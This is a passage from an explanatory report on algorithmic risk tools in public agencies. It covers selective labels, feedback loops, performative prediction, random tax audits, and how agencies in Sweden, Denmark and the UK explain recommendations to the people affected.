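There is little direct evidence that replying to staff reports about recommendation tools keeps staff reporting. The Robodebt staff who stopped questioning decisions also faced pressure that a polite reply would not have removed, and the royal commission had no trial to support its call for managers to respond to feedback. McGuinness and colleagues note that Sweden's employment service learned from its pilot that a profiling tool needs the support of caseworkers and managers to succeed. This is consistent with replies being useful but doesn't test whether they are. An agency could test this cheaply by replying to reports in a random half of its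 offices and counting the reports per 1,000 recommendations over the next year. It should also count how many reports identify a real fault, since replies might just encourage more reports of every kind.

A stronger reason to tell staff what changed is that caseworkers who have learned to distrust the tool's scores for former shop workers will keep correcting them after analysts have repaired the model. This reason holds even if replies have no effect on reporting. A useful reply might read: "Twelve of you reported that scores for former shop workers were too low. We checked 400 cases and you were right. Scores calculated from 1 June include a correction, so please don't add your own."

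## When a tool distorts the evidence used to check it

An agency can compare scores with outcomes only if it knows the outcomes and the tool has not changed them. The check on the former shop workers met both conditions, because the agency recorded what happened to all 400 and none of them had received extra help. With many tools, one of these conditions is not met. A benefits office usually finds out that a claim was wrong only if somebody checks it, so a tool that selects claims for checking also determines which errors the office can learn about, which is another form of the selective labels problem. An employment office learns who found work, but by then it has given extra support to the people its tool flagged. If one of them finds a job because of that support, a correct warning will appear in the records as a wrong prediction.

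### A loop that confirms itself

Suppose a benefits office covers two districts, East and West, with 10,000 claims each. In both, 10% of claims contain an error. The office checked 100 claims in each district and found 12 errors in East and 8 in West. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time, but because of this gap the office's tool assigns all of next year's 1,000 checks to East.

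Inspectors find about 100 errors in those checks. East's record is now 112 errors in 1,100 checks, or 10.2%, while West's is still 8%. East therefore stays at the top of the list every year, even though the office's estimate for East is now almost exactly right. The tool predicts an error rate of about 10% and inspectors find about 10%, so the usual monitoring does not detect a problem.

Then the error rate in West rises to 25%, perhaps because a new form confuses people there. West now has 2,500 wrong claims, but nobody finds out because no claims there are checked. An office in this position can still calculate its tool's precision, since it has checked all the flagged claims, but it can't calculate recall because it doesn't know how many wrong claims the tool didn't flag.

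The remedy is to check some claims in West at random. A hundred random checks would find about 25 errors. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 0.043, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 16.5% and 33.5%, far above the 8% on record. The office would also find more errors by moving these checks from East, where the same 100 would have found only about 10.

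The margin depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the district, so 100 checks would give nearly the same margin for a million claims. But the office could easily miss a small change, such as a rise in West's rate from 10% to 13%, because the margin would be more than six points. It would need about 860 checks to measure a rate near 10% to within two points.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

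The office in this example made the extreme choice to send every check to one district. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove that a similar loop can develop even when an agency starts by dividing its visits between two areas.

They imagine one police officer, two areas called red and black, and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is thus both the system's estimate of the red area's share of crime and the chance that she patrols that area the next day.

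If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on luck and on the starting mix of balls. With 12 red and 8 black balls at the start, it will settle at 60% on average, but could easily settle at 50% or 70%. More years of data won't bring it to the correct figure of 50%.

A small real difference in crime between the areas makes the outcome worse. Say a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in the red area and 11% of the time in the black one. Black balls accumulate slightly faster, so patrols go to the black area more often and find more crime there, which adds still more black balls. In the long run, all patrols go to the black area, although it has only 52% of the crime.

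Ensign and colleagues also simulated the process with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the busiest region 56.7% of the time and to the second busiest otherwise, but the model ended up sending them all to the busiest. Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because people can report crimes even where there are no patrols. Even when the researchers gave these reports the same weight as crimes that officers discovered, however, the simulation settled on the wrong division of patrols.

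Their correction gives less weight to discoveries from places the police visit often. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another with the same crime rate, they will discover nine times as much crime in the first. Discarding 90% of the discoveries from the first area and 10% of those from the second leaves equal numbers. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct division.

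The correction works only if every area gets some visits, so it could not have helped the benefits office, which had no new results from West to reweight. It also depends on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at the true rate in every area, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed. For a benefits office, the equivalent of residents' reports would be tip-offs, which may be just as uneven.

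### When help makes a correct warning look wrong

Patrols in the urn model have no effect on crime, but support for jobseekers is supposed to help them find work. Frequent checks make a district look worse because inspectors find more there. Effective support distorts the records in the opposite direction, by making the group that receives it look better.

The invented agency flags 2,000 people, of whom 1,000 would stay unemployed with only the ordinary service. Suppose intensive support gets 400 of those 1,000 into work. A year later, 600 flagged people are still unemployed, and the tool's precision appears to be 30% instead of 50%. If the support had worked for everyone, precision would have appeared to be 0%. A manager who judged the tool by this figure might scrap it because the support had worked.

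Retraining on these records can do more damage. If support reduces the risk of people like the warehouse worker from 42% to 25%, a model fitted to their outcomes will give the next such person a score of 0.25, below the threshold of 0.35. He will get only the ordinary service, and his real risk will be 42% again. A later model, fitted to the outcomes of people like him, will raise the score again.

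Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a shift in the data caused by using the model. In effect, the agency causes this drift itself. Selective labels are different because the errors in West exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

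This worry long predates machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that an authoritative economic forecast would always invalidate itself, because people would act on it. Later scholars replied that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction that comes true after people react to it, if outcomes change smoothly with the prediction. Outcomes don't change smoothly when support depends on a threshold. No score is correct for the warehouse worker, because a score of 0.42 gets him support that lowers his risk to 25%, while a score of 0.25 gets him no support and leaves his risk at 42%.

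Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the agency could score a random 41% of people like the warehouse worker just above 0.35 and the rest just below. About 35% of the whole group would then stay unemployed, as predicted, but the agency would be rationing support by lottery to make its scores accurate.

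An employment office needs to predict what would happen to jobseekers without extra support. It can test that prediction only on people who didn't get the support, and if everyone above the threshold gets it, nobody with a high score is left to test. When there are too few places, the agency can draw lots, for example among 50 people with equal claims to 20 places. The 30 who lose get the ordinary service, so the agency can check the scores against their outcomes. It can also compare their outcomes with the winners' to measure how well the support works. The lottery covers only people near the cut-off, but the agency still fills every place.

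### Random audits in the United States

Tax authorities face the selective labels problem whenever they choose returns to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) addresses it with the National Research Program, which groups returns by income and other characteristics, draws a random sample from each group, and examines the sampled returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to fit its main model for scoring individual returns. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, note that the IRS does not fit that model to data from ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns. The model is therefore not trained on returns it helped select.

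GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that the random programme's sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources. It now also uses AI to choose the sample. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, it drew 1,500 at random from groups covering the whole population and chose the other 2,500 because the model predicted a large adjustment. Those 2,500 are useful for collecting tax but, on their own, bring back the problem the programme was meant to solve.

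Shrinking the sample of random audits weakens estimates for small groups the most. The sample used to contain more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, and now contains fewer than 500. In a simple random sample, that would more than double the margin of error. The IRS told GAO that it was exploring ways to fill such gaps with results from ordinary audits, which it would have to correct for how officials had chosen them. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had almost 10,000 fewer audit and collection staff in January 2026 than in fiscal year 2024. The sample could be cut further, since random audits bring in less money than ordinary ones and are an obvious target for savings.

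Even a random audit records only the problems the examiner finds. To allow for what examiners miss, the IRS raises its estimate of the tax lost through individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot with very wealthy taxpayers, high-wealth specialists generally found different problems from those the programme's usual examiners found in the same returns.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows what an agency can discover with random audits. It estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. The researchers inferred race from names and neighbourhoods, so the estimate is a range. The gap was also large among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, for whom the IRS selects most audits automatically.

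Ordinary audits could not explain the gap because they provide no data on people the IRS did not audit. The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of selecting EITC claimants for audit. The simulated system audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants when it aimed to find wrongly claimed credits, which is the stated purpose of the main IRS programme for EITC claimants. It audited them at lower rates when it aimed to find as much unreported tax as possible.

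Much of the difference comes from people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. They owe the most and are disproportionately not Black, but only part of what they owe is a wrongly claimed credit. A system designed to find only wrongly claimed credits gives them too little priority, and its audit results would never reveal the mistake. Auditing them would cost more per case but uncover more unpaid tax. The researchers could not disclose the IRS selection process, so their explanation rests on simulated versions of it.

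### Combining revenue with an estimate

Random audits and targeted audits need the same examiners. Henderson and colleagues designed a method that serves both purposes with one set of audits. A model predicts how much each audit would recover, and the method sorts returns into bins by predicted amount. It then draws returns at random, favouring the high bins but leaving some chance for every return. To estimate the total for the population, analysts weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a one in 100 chance counts for 100 returns.

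The researchers tested this on returns from the random programme for 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population. Each method could choose 600 returns a year. The table shows how much tax each method recovered over the whole period and how far its estimates of average under-reporting were from the true average.

| Method | Tax recovered | Average error (bias) | Spread of errors | Audits that found almost nothing |
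|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% of audits at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| The new method | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

The new method nearly eliminated the bias and recovered only about 5% less tax than pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance. But its estimates are widely spread, because a return that counts for 100 can make the estimate jump if it hides a large sum. With bias and spread combined, a single estimate from the new method would typically miss the truth by about 31%, compared with 19% for pure targeting.

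An agency might still prefer the new method, because random errors tend to cancel out over several years and bias does not. Henderson and colleagues argue that biased estimates are unacceptable for many public purposes, and the IRS treats unbiased estimates as a policy priority. But the simple mixture in the second row had the lowest typical error of the four, about 10%, and is much easier to explain to staff. An office that needs a rough warning more than an official statistic could reasonably choose it.

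### Norway's random sample, and Italy's substitute

The Norwegian tax administration built its tool from a random sample of audits. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) reports that the administration identified about 350,000 taxpayers who had claimed high deductions for 2013 (the paper's data section says about 300,000) and audited a random 15,000 of them. It then fitted a model to the results, using around 50 characteristics of each taxpayer, and for 2014 it audited everyone whose risk score passed a threshold. It corrected 20% of returns in the random audits and 63% among people just above the threshold.

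The random sample also gave the administration information about people below the threshold, whom it would otherwise not have audited. The threshold was a risk score of at least 0.82. The researchers estimate that auditing someone with a score of 0.4 would bring in about 2,100 kroner, counting the tax recovered and more honest returns over the next two years, while an audit cost about 1,330 kroner. Judged only by costs and revenue, the administration was auditing far too few people, and it could not have learned this from its targeted audits alone.

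The study also measured how much an intervention altered later data. The year after a random audit, people claimed about 2,100 kroner less in deductions than similar unaudited people. But deductions also fell among the unaudited people, from an average of about 49,000 kroner to 36,000, because an unusually high claim is often a one-off. An agency that compared only audited people before and after would have attributed a fall of more than 14,000 kroner to the audits. A model fitted to the later returns could likewise rate these people as low-risk without accounting for why their claims had fallen.

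Some agencies have no random audits to use. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues worked around this in Italy, where the revenue agency has five years to audit a return. The agency sometimes passes over a return in one year and audits it later, which shows what an earlier audit would have found. When the researchers replaced the least promising 10% of audits with returns that their model ranked highly and that the agency had audited in a later year, detected evasion rose by 39%.

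The gain depends on how well the late audits represent the returns the agency had passed over. Battaglini and colleagues argue that officials have no reason to postpone a promising audit, and they found that late audits gave similar results to other audits. But officials still chose which returns to audit late, and if they never audited a certain kind of return in any of the five years, the method cannot show what those returns contain. For the same reason, it would not tell the benefits office anything about West.

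### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

If most people are honest, random checks will fall mostly on honest people. In the test by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of random audits found almost nothing, and in Norway the administration left about 80% of randomly sampled returns unchanged. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. Løyland and colleagues cite research in which people became less compliant after random audits had found them compliant. Sahadi (2026) reports in *What are your chances of being audited now that the IRS is using AI?* that part of the appeal of AI in tax offices is the hope of sparing honest people from audits.

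Random audits affect a small share of taxpayers. The US has about 148 million returns, so 4,000 research audits affect one return in 37,000. Targeted audits also burden honest people. More than a third of the most narrowly targeted audits in the American test found almost nothing, as did a similar share of those just above Norway's threshold. Without random audits, an agency that keeps auditing the wrong people is less likely to discover this, and the same people bear the burden every year.

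Agencies can also make the checks less burdensome. Norway's audits were office-based, and most people whose returns needed no correction never knew about them, because officials could approve the returns from information they already had. A benefits office could first compare a randomly selected claim with payroll records and write to the claimant only if something didn't match. It could also keep paying in the meantime, which HMRC did not do in its 2025 child benefit checks.

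A smaller sample gives a wider margin of error, as with the EITC returns, and a lighter check misses more errors. An agency can limit these problems by concentrating random checks on the groups its tool rarely selects, which it knows least about. In the two-district example, the agency needs no extra random checks in East, as long as it records how it chose the claims there.

In some services, even a small random check would be hard to justify. Few people would accept child protection visits to randomly chosen families, or a lottery that leaves some high-risk reports uninvestigated. Researchers can instead use existing differences in how cases are decided. Battaglini and colleagues describe a study of bail in which cases reached judges almost at random and some judges were more lenient than others. The outcomes of people released by lenient judges indicated what might have happened to similar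 people detained by stricter judges if they had been released. Data from outside the agency can also help, such as the hospital records in the child protection trial.

### What staff agreement does to the data

When staff depart from the tool's recommendations, they also create some of the differences that analysts need. If they always follow it, the records won't show which wrong claims it missed. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and 45 of the 900 unflagged claims are wrong. If staff check only the flagged claims, they will find none of those 45 errors, and the analysts who build the next model will have no examples of the mistakes that matter most.

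Suppose staff also open 30 unflagged claims because something about them seems odd, and find nine errors. The agency now knows that the tool misses some wrong claims, and it can study what the nine have in common. It should not conclude that 30% of unflagged claims are wrong, because staff chose the ones that looked suspicious. A random sample of 100 unflagged claims would contain about five errors and give a better estimate of the overall rate. But five cases are too few to show a pattern, so the agency benefits from having both samples.

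Researchers could compare Allegheny's faulty low scores with investigators' findings because screeners had often departed from those scores. In a service like Poland's, where staff rarely departed from the tool's output, analysts would have had almost no cases to study.

The distortion is worse if the agency treats staff decisions as the outcome. Suppose caseworkers confirm all 100 flagged people as "needs support", but only 50 of them need it. If analysts treat those confirmations as correct, the tool appears to be 100% precise, and a new model trained on them will reproduce all 50 mistakes. An employment office should instead use later employment records, adjusted for support as described above. A fraud team should count confirmed findings, preferably from people who did not see the score.

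Inspectors who know that the tool flagged a claim may spend two hours on it but only 20 minutes on a randomly chosen one. They will then find more problems in the flagged claims partly because they looked harder. Hiding the score from investigators, as Allegheny does, avoids this. A benefits office could mix random cases into the inspectors' list without marking them. It should tell inspectors that, say, one case in ten is random, because otherwise they will count every randomly chosen claimant who proves honest as a mistake by the tool and trust it too little. After an inspector closes a case, the office can add to the record whether it came from the tool's flag, a tip-off, a colleague's suspicion or a random draw.

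## Explaining a recommendation to the person affected

An inspector can check a claim fairly without knowing why it is on her list, but the claimant who has to find payslips needs to know why, because she may be the only person who can see that the office has made a mistake. For example, when HMRC suspended child benefit based on flight records, only the parents knew that they had come home by ferry.

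### Four things a person may need to hear

A person affected by a recommendation may need to know that the agency used a tool, which facts about them counted, why the official decided as they did, and what they can correct or do next. Agencies often explain the model, for example with a list of factors produced by SHAP. At best, this explanation covers the facts that counted, but it may leave out the official's reasons and what the person can do next.

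Suppose the agency had sent the warehouse worker such a list: "Age: 54. No vocational qualification." The list would accurately explain his score of 0.42, but it would not explain why his caseworker left him in the ordinary service, which she did because a former colleague had promised him a job. Even if she had followed the flag, the list would not give her reasons. She might have heard nothing in the interview that contradicted the score, or been short of time. It also would not tell him whom to call if his file was wrong, because the model has no information about the agency's procedures.

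A jobseeker who does not know about the tool will probably assume that the caseworker formed an opinion of him during their conversation. He may then try to make a better impression next time, but he needs to check his file instead.

People also differ in what they want to know. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed people with little knowledge of AI about two systems, one that predicted employment and one that monitored health. Participants asked questions, heard the answers and decided whether they would adopt the system. Those who saw high risks wanted to know why an organisation would use it, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Participants grew more confident after the explanations, but they had trouble judging how much they had understood. A caseworker could therefore learn more by asking a jobseeker what he would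 do if one of the facts were wrong than by asking "Is that clear?"

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They hoped people could use them to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, without having to know how the model works.

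Software can search for such a statement. If the person's score is above the threshold, the software looks for an altered version of their file that scores below it and is as close as possible to the original. Its designers have to define "close" by deciding, for instance, whether an 18-year difference in age is a bigger change than gaining or losing a driving licence.

Recourse is a change the person can make that would alter the result. A counterfactual explanation can be accurate without offering recourse.

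A 58-year-old woman who has lost her job as a home-care worker registers with the invented agency. She scores 0.41, above the threshold of 0.35, and her caseworker enrols her in intensive support. At her local office, this means compulsory weekly sessions, and she would rather spend the time applying for jobs. Her file doesn't show that she has had a driving licence for 30 years.

| Change to her file | New score | What she could do about it |
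|---|---|---|
| Age 40 instead of 58 | 0.29 | Nothing |
| Driving licence on file | 0.31 | Show the licence she already has |
| A vocational certificate | 0.33 | Take a course lasting several months |
| An address in the next district | 0.34 | Move house |

Suppose an algorithmic tool flagged a 58-year-old woman, and she would have fallen below the threshold if her licence had been on file or if she had been 40. Telling her about the licence is useful because she can act on it right away. The explanation about her age is also accurate, but she can't do anything with it unless she suspects age discrimination, in which case a lawyer might want to know it.

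The certificate is a harder case because earning one would lower her score but might not improve her chances of finding work, as with the warehouse worker's missing qualification. The agency should recommend the course only if it has separate evidence that the course helps people get jobs.

Someone also has to choose which counterfactual to show her. A program that picked the one with the fewest changed fields could as easily suggest moving house as producing the licence. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the Swedish employment service's letters to jobseekers, warns that a change feasible for one person may not be feasible for another, so a formal letter may be a poor place for such suggestions. It proposes letting jobseekers put their own questions to the software, such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" This would be technically easy, but jobseekers could mistake the answers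 for careers advice.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the agency gets more places next month and lowers its threshold to 0.30, the woman will be flagged again, even with her corrected score of 0.31. The agency should either date the statement or promise to apply the old threshold to anyone who corrects a mistake in time.

Some jobseekers will want the flag. A man whose record also omits his licence, but who hopes for intensive support, would lose his automatic place if he corrected the record. If the agency tells him this, it gives him a reason not to report the error.

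### Two letters about the same flag

The agency could send the woman this letter:

> "We have used a statistical analysis to assess your distance from the labour market. Intensive support will benefit you most. The main factors in your case were age, mobility, occupation and region."

Or it could send this one:

> "We use a computer tool to estimate how likely people are to be out of work a year after they register. About 41 of every 100 people with your estimate are out of work at that point. We currently enrol people in intensive support if their figure is above 35, a limit that depends on how many places we have. The tool does not estimate what kind of help would suit you. Your file gives your age as 58 and your last job as home-care worker, and it lists no driving licence. If it listed one, your figure would be 31 and the tool would not have recommended intensive support. I followed the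 recommendation because you told me on 3 May that you had no job interviews arranged. If this has changed, or if anything in your file is wrong, please call me by 17 May. I can correct your file the same day, and you do not have to attend any sessions until I have replied."

The woman can't tell from the first letter that "mobility" means a missing licence. The claim that intensive support will benefit her most is also unfounded, because the tool predicts only unemployment.

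After the second letter, she can send in her licence and tell the caseworker that she has been invited to two interviews since 3 May. The interviews have nothing to do with the model, but they show that the caseworker's own reason is out of date. No explanation of the score would have revealed this.

The second letter takes longer to read, and some people will stop after the first paragraph. An agency could put the missing licence and the deadline at the top and test which version leads more people to correct mistakes.

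### The Swedish employment service's letters

The Swedish service has sent letters not much better than the first of these. Since 2020 it has used a tool to help decide who gets a place on Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers choose a provider that offers them training or guidance. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a neural network estimates each person's chance of finding a job within six months, using 26 pieces of information about the person and data about their postal area. The service combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and puts them in one of three categories: too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

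In its letter to a jobseeker it accepts, the service explains that it compared their information with statistics to assess how near they are to the job market. A reader might take "near" to mean physical distance. The service names four factors, such as city of residence and unemployment history, but doesn't say what the jobseeker's file contains or whether each factor counted for or against them. Jobseekers whom the service turns down have more reason to want an explanation, but they receive a written statement only if they ask for one.

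*Too Far Away from the Job Market* compares this with a letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about a reduced sickness benefit. The agency told the recipient that it considered their ability to work to have improved because they had worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time, for over three months. The recipient can object that the hours are wrong, or that working those hours has not made them any healthier. They can also infer the counterfactual that the agency would not have drawn this conclusion if they had worked half-time or less.

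Some of the employment service's explanations are misleading as well as vague. The software always lists the length of unemployment first, under a phrase meaning "in your case", although this factor matters less and less for people who have been unemployed for a long time. The other factors relate only to the estimated chance of finding a job, which is one part of the decision. For example, the service refuses a place to a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work, because he is "too near" to the job market. If his age lowered the estimate considerably, the letter would name age as a factor in the refusal, although it counted in favour of giving him a place. The software picks these factors with LIME, a method that fits a simpler model to similar cases and can give different explanations for the same prediction.

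The service also adjusts the limits between the three categories to meet enrolment targets that depend on its budget, but it does not mention the limits in its letters or on its website. So it may tell a woman she is too far from the job market because it has moved the limit, even though her situation has not changed.

A caseworker signs the letter, but the software generates the explanation from a template, and the service instructs caseworkers not to change it. Caseworkers would struggle to give their own reasons anyway, because they are expected to follow the recommendation. To overrule a refusal, they have to contact a special working group, which rarely grants exceptions.

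The study suggests a more honest wording. The service would explain that a tool estimates the need for support, that it uses the estimate and its "current enrolment criteria" to place people in one of three categories, and which category the person is in. The caseworker would add "I agree with this assessment" only if she agreed. The letter leaves out the list of factors because LIME is unreliable.

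That makes the letter more accurate but gives the jobseeker less to check. The service could instead print the facts it holds, such as "unemployed since 4 January; upper secondary education; no driving licence", without claiming to know how much each one counted. A jobseeker can spot a wrong date without knowing its weight in the model. The study does recommend giving more information if the service simplifies its procedure. For example, if the tool rated need for support from 0 to 10, the letter could tell someone that they scored 4 and that the service recommends the programme for scores from 3 to 7.

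Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined the same service more broadly. They too found its explanations inadequate and its decisions hard to contest, and added that managers lacked a thorough technical understanding of the tool. They recommend involving jobseekers more in decisions and giving caseworkers more discretion. They point out that people can better judge whether an appeal is worthwhile if they know whether their case was clear or borderline. In the invented agency, a jobseeker with a score of 0.36 has much more reason to check small details in her file than one with a score of 0.80.

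*Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the wording of the letters and does not test how jobseekers read them. Some may understand more than the analysis implies, because people fill gaps with common sense. Someone who has been out of work for a month can guess why the service considers her close to the job market, but she may guess wrongly and believe she has understood.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

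Explanations can increase public trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked people to react to a visa refusal or a suspicion of welfare fraud in which an algorithm had played a part. Explaining the reasons raised the perceived trustworthiness of the decision more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of this trust extended to the human official. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

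In *Explainable AI for government* (2024), Aoki, Tatsumi and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in experiments with senior officers of Japanese companies. Each explanation described either the inputs, the results for a group, a similar case, or a counterfactual. In one scenario a ministry rejected the company's grant application, and in the other the tax authority selected the company for an inspection. Receiving an explanation generally improved participants' attitudes to the decision, but the detailed results differed between the scenarios, so the experiments do not show which kind is best.

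These experiments measured how people felt about a decision, not whether they could find a mistake in it. A participant reading about an invented visa application can't check the file against her own memory. The home-care worker can, and the explanation is most useful to her when it lowers her trust in the score. For example, if she has a driving licence but reads that her file shows none, she should stop believing the score.

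An agency that judged its letters by a trust survey could therefore choose the worse letter. Suppose it sends 1,000 people a vague, friendly letter, and 100 of them have a mistake in their file. The recipients report high trust, and five of the 100 ask for a correction. The agency sends another 1,000 people a letter that lists the facts on file. In this group, 100 people also have a mistake, but 60 of them ask for a correction, and average trust is lower because those 60 have discovered that the agency was wrong about them. The second letter is better for the people affected and gives the agency more accurate data.

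To test this, researchers could send different letters to real jobseekers and have staff check a random sample of their files against original documents. They could then count how many recipients of each letter noticed the mistakes staff found. They should also count unfounded objections, since people would also report most mistakes if a letter led everyone to complain.

### What happened when Denmark told jobseekers their risk

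Letters can also change what people do next. Between July 2015 and August 2017, newly unemployed people in Denmark could answer an online survey to prepare for their first meeting with a caseworker, and about 40% did. A decision tree used their answers and official records to predict who was at high risk of being unemployed for 26 weeks or more. People in this group saw an extra paragraph on the screen warning that "reentering employment might be challenging for you" because similar people had found it harder than others to get a job. It recommended that they plan their next steps with their caseworker.

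The employment agency hoped to correct excessive optimism, which was common. Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024) report in *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling* that among similar people who did not receive the warning, only 2% expected to need more than six months to find a job, but 40% were still without one after six months.

The researchers estimated the warning's effect from the way the decision tree used age. For example, someone with a health education and no job in the previous year received the warning only if she was over 29. People just above and just below such a limit should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the warning. (A woman who had just passed the limit could have received an accurate and useless counterfactual explanation: the agency would not have warned her a few weeks earlier.)

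People just above the limits were 6.8 percentage points less likely to be receiving unemployment benefits 26 weeks later, a relative fall of about 16%. But they left benefits for different reasons. The table shows the estimated effects after 26 weeks in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | On unemployment benefits | In paid work | Other changes |
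|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their late twenties | −29.7* | +14.2 | Education benefits +6.8* |
| Women in their late twenties | −4.6 | −9.4 | Parental leave +5.9*; no job and no benefits +9.5* |
| Men in their mid-fifties | −1.9 | −5.5 | Sickness benefits +3.5; no job and no benefits +4.5 |
| Women in their mid-fifties | −8.9* | +5.3 | No other clear change |

Harmon and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of job search. Someone who learns that jobs are harder to find than she thought may search harder. But the news also makes searching seem less worthwhile, so she may stop if she has a tolerable alternative, such as parental leave or sickness benefits. The young men and older women seem to have reacted mainly by searching harder, and the young women and older men mainly by stopping.

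The evidence that the warning got people into work is weaker than the evidence that it got them off unemployment benefits. None of the four estimates for paid work is statistically significant. The very large effect for young men comes from a sample of 454 people, and the fall in benefit receipt among older women had shrunk to 2.1 points after a year. Leaving the job search isn't always a bad outcome, since nearly all the young women on parental leave had been expecting a child when they answered the survey.

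Caseworkers also learned who was in the high-risk group, but Harmon and colleagues found no sign that caseworkers met those people more often or assigned them to more programmes. In interviews, most caseworkers said they did not rely on the risk assessment. So the agency gave people discouraging news and referred them for advice to staff who mostly did not rely on the prediction. It did not tell the people assessed which of their characteristics had counted or how to correct a mistake.

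This doesn't mean that agencies should hide the risk, because the study compares one particular warning with no warning. A message that included a concrete next step might have encouraged more people. An agency could test that by randomly varying the wording. It should also record where people go when they leave unemployment, because counting exits alone would have made the Danish warning look like a success for everyone.

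### Secrecy and the UK's benefit reviews

Some agencies withhold explanations on purpose. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and checks existing claims through its Targeted Case Review programme. In December 2024, a minister said that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select claims for these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In 2026, the department confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help select them (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

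The department argues that the model will help officials decide which of many claims to review first, and that staff will make every decision about a claim. Its most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The department will not disclose some of the criteria because it believes disclosure would threaten the integrity of the benefit system.

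There is a good argument for selecting claims better. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, a lower share than the department had expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that criticises the programme, gives 21%. At that rate, 1,000 reviews find 210 errors and put 790 people through a check that finds nothing. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, the department could find the same 210 errors with 500 reviews, and only 290 people would go through a check that found nothing. Claimants would benefit in this way only if the department then carried out fewer reviews.

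The department already uses a model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department told Parliament that this model identifies high-risk advances about three times better than a control group.

Critics fear the new model will select some groups unfairly. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that a February 2024 internal assessment of the advances model found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These differences need explaining, though they don't prove discrimination, since error rates may differ between groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab thinks a model trained on past data could carry similar biases into the reviews.

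Campaigners complain in Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) demands documents with minimal explanation. Claimants have 14 days to send evidence, which may mean finding papers from years ago, and they often do not understand why the department is reviewing them, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab's research as reported in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów*. The Lab wants the department to give better reasons, ask for fewer documents and review nobody more than once a year. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and conclude that their accounts raise significant questions about whether the process can stay fair.

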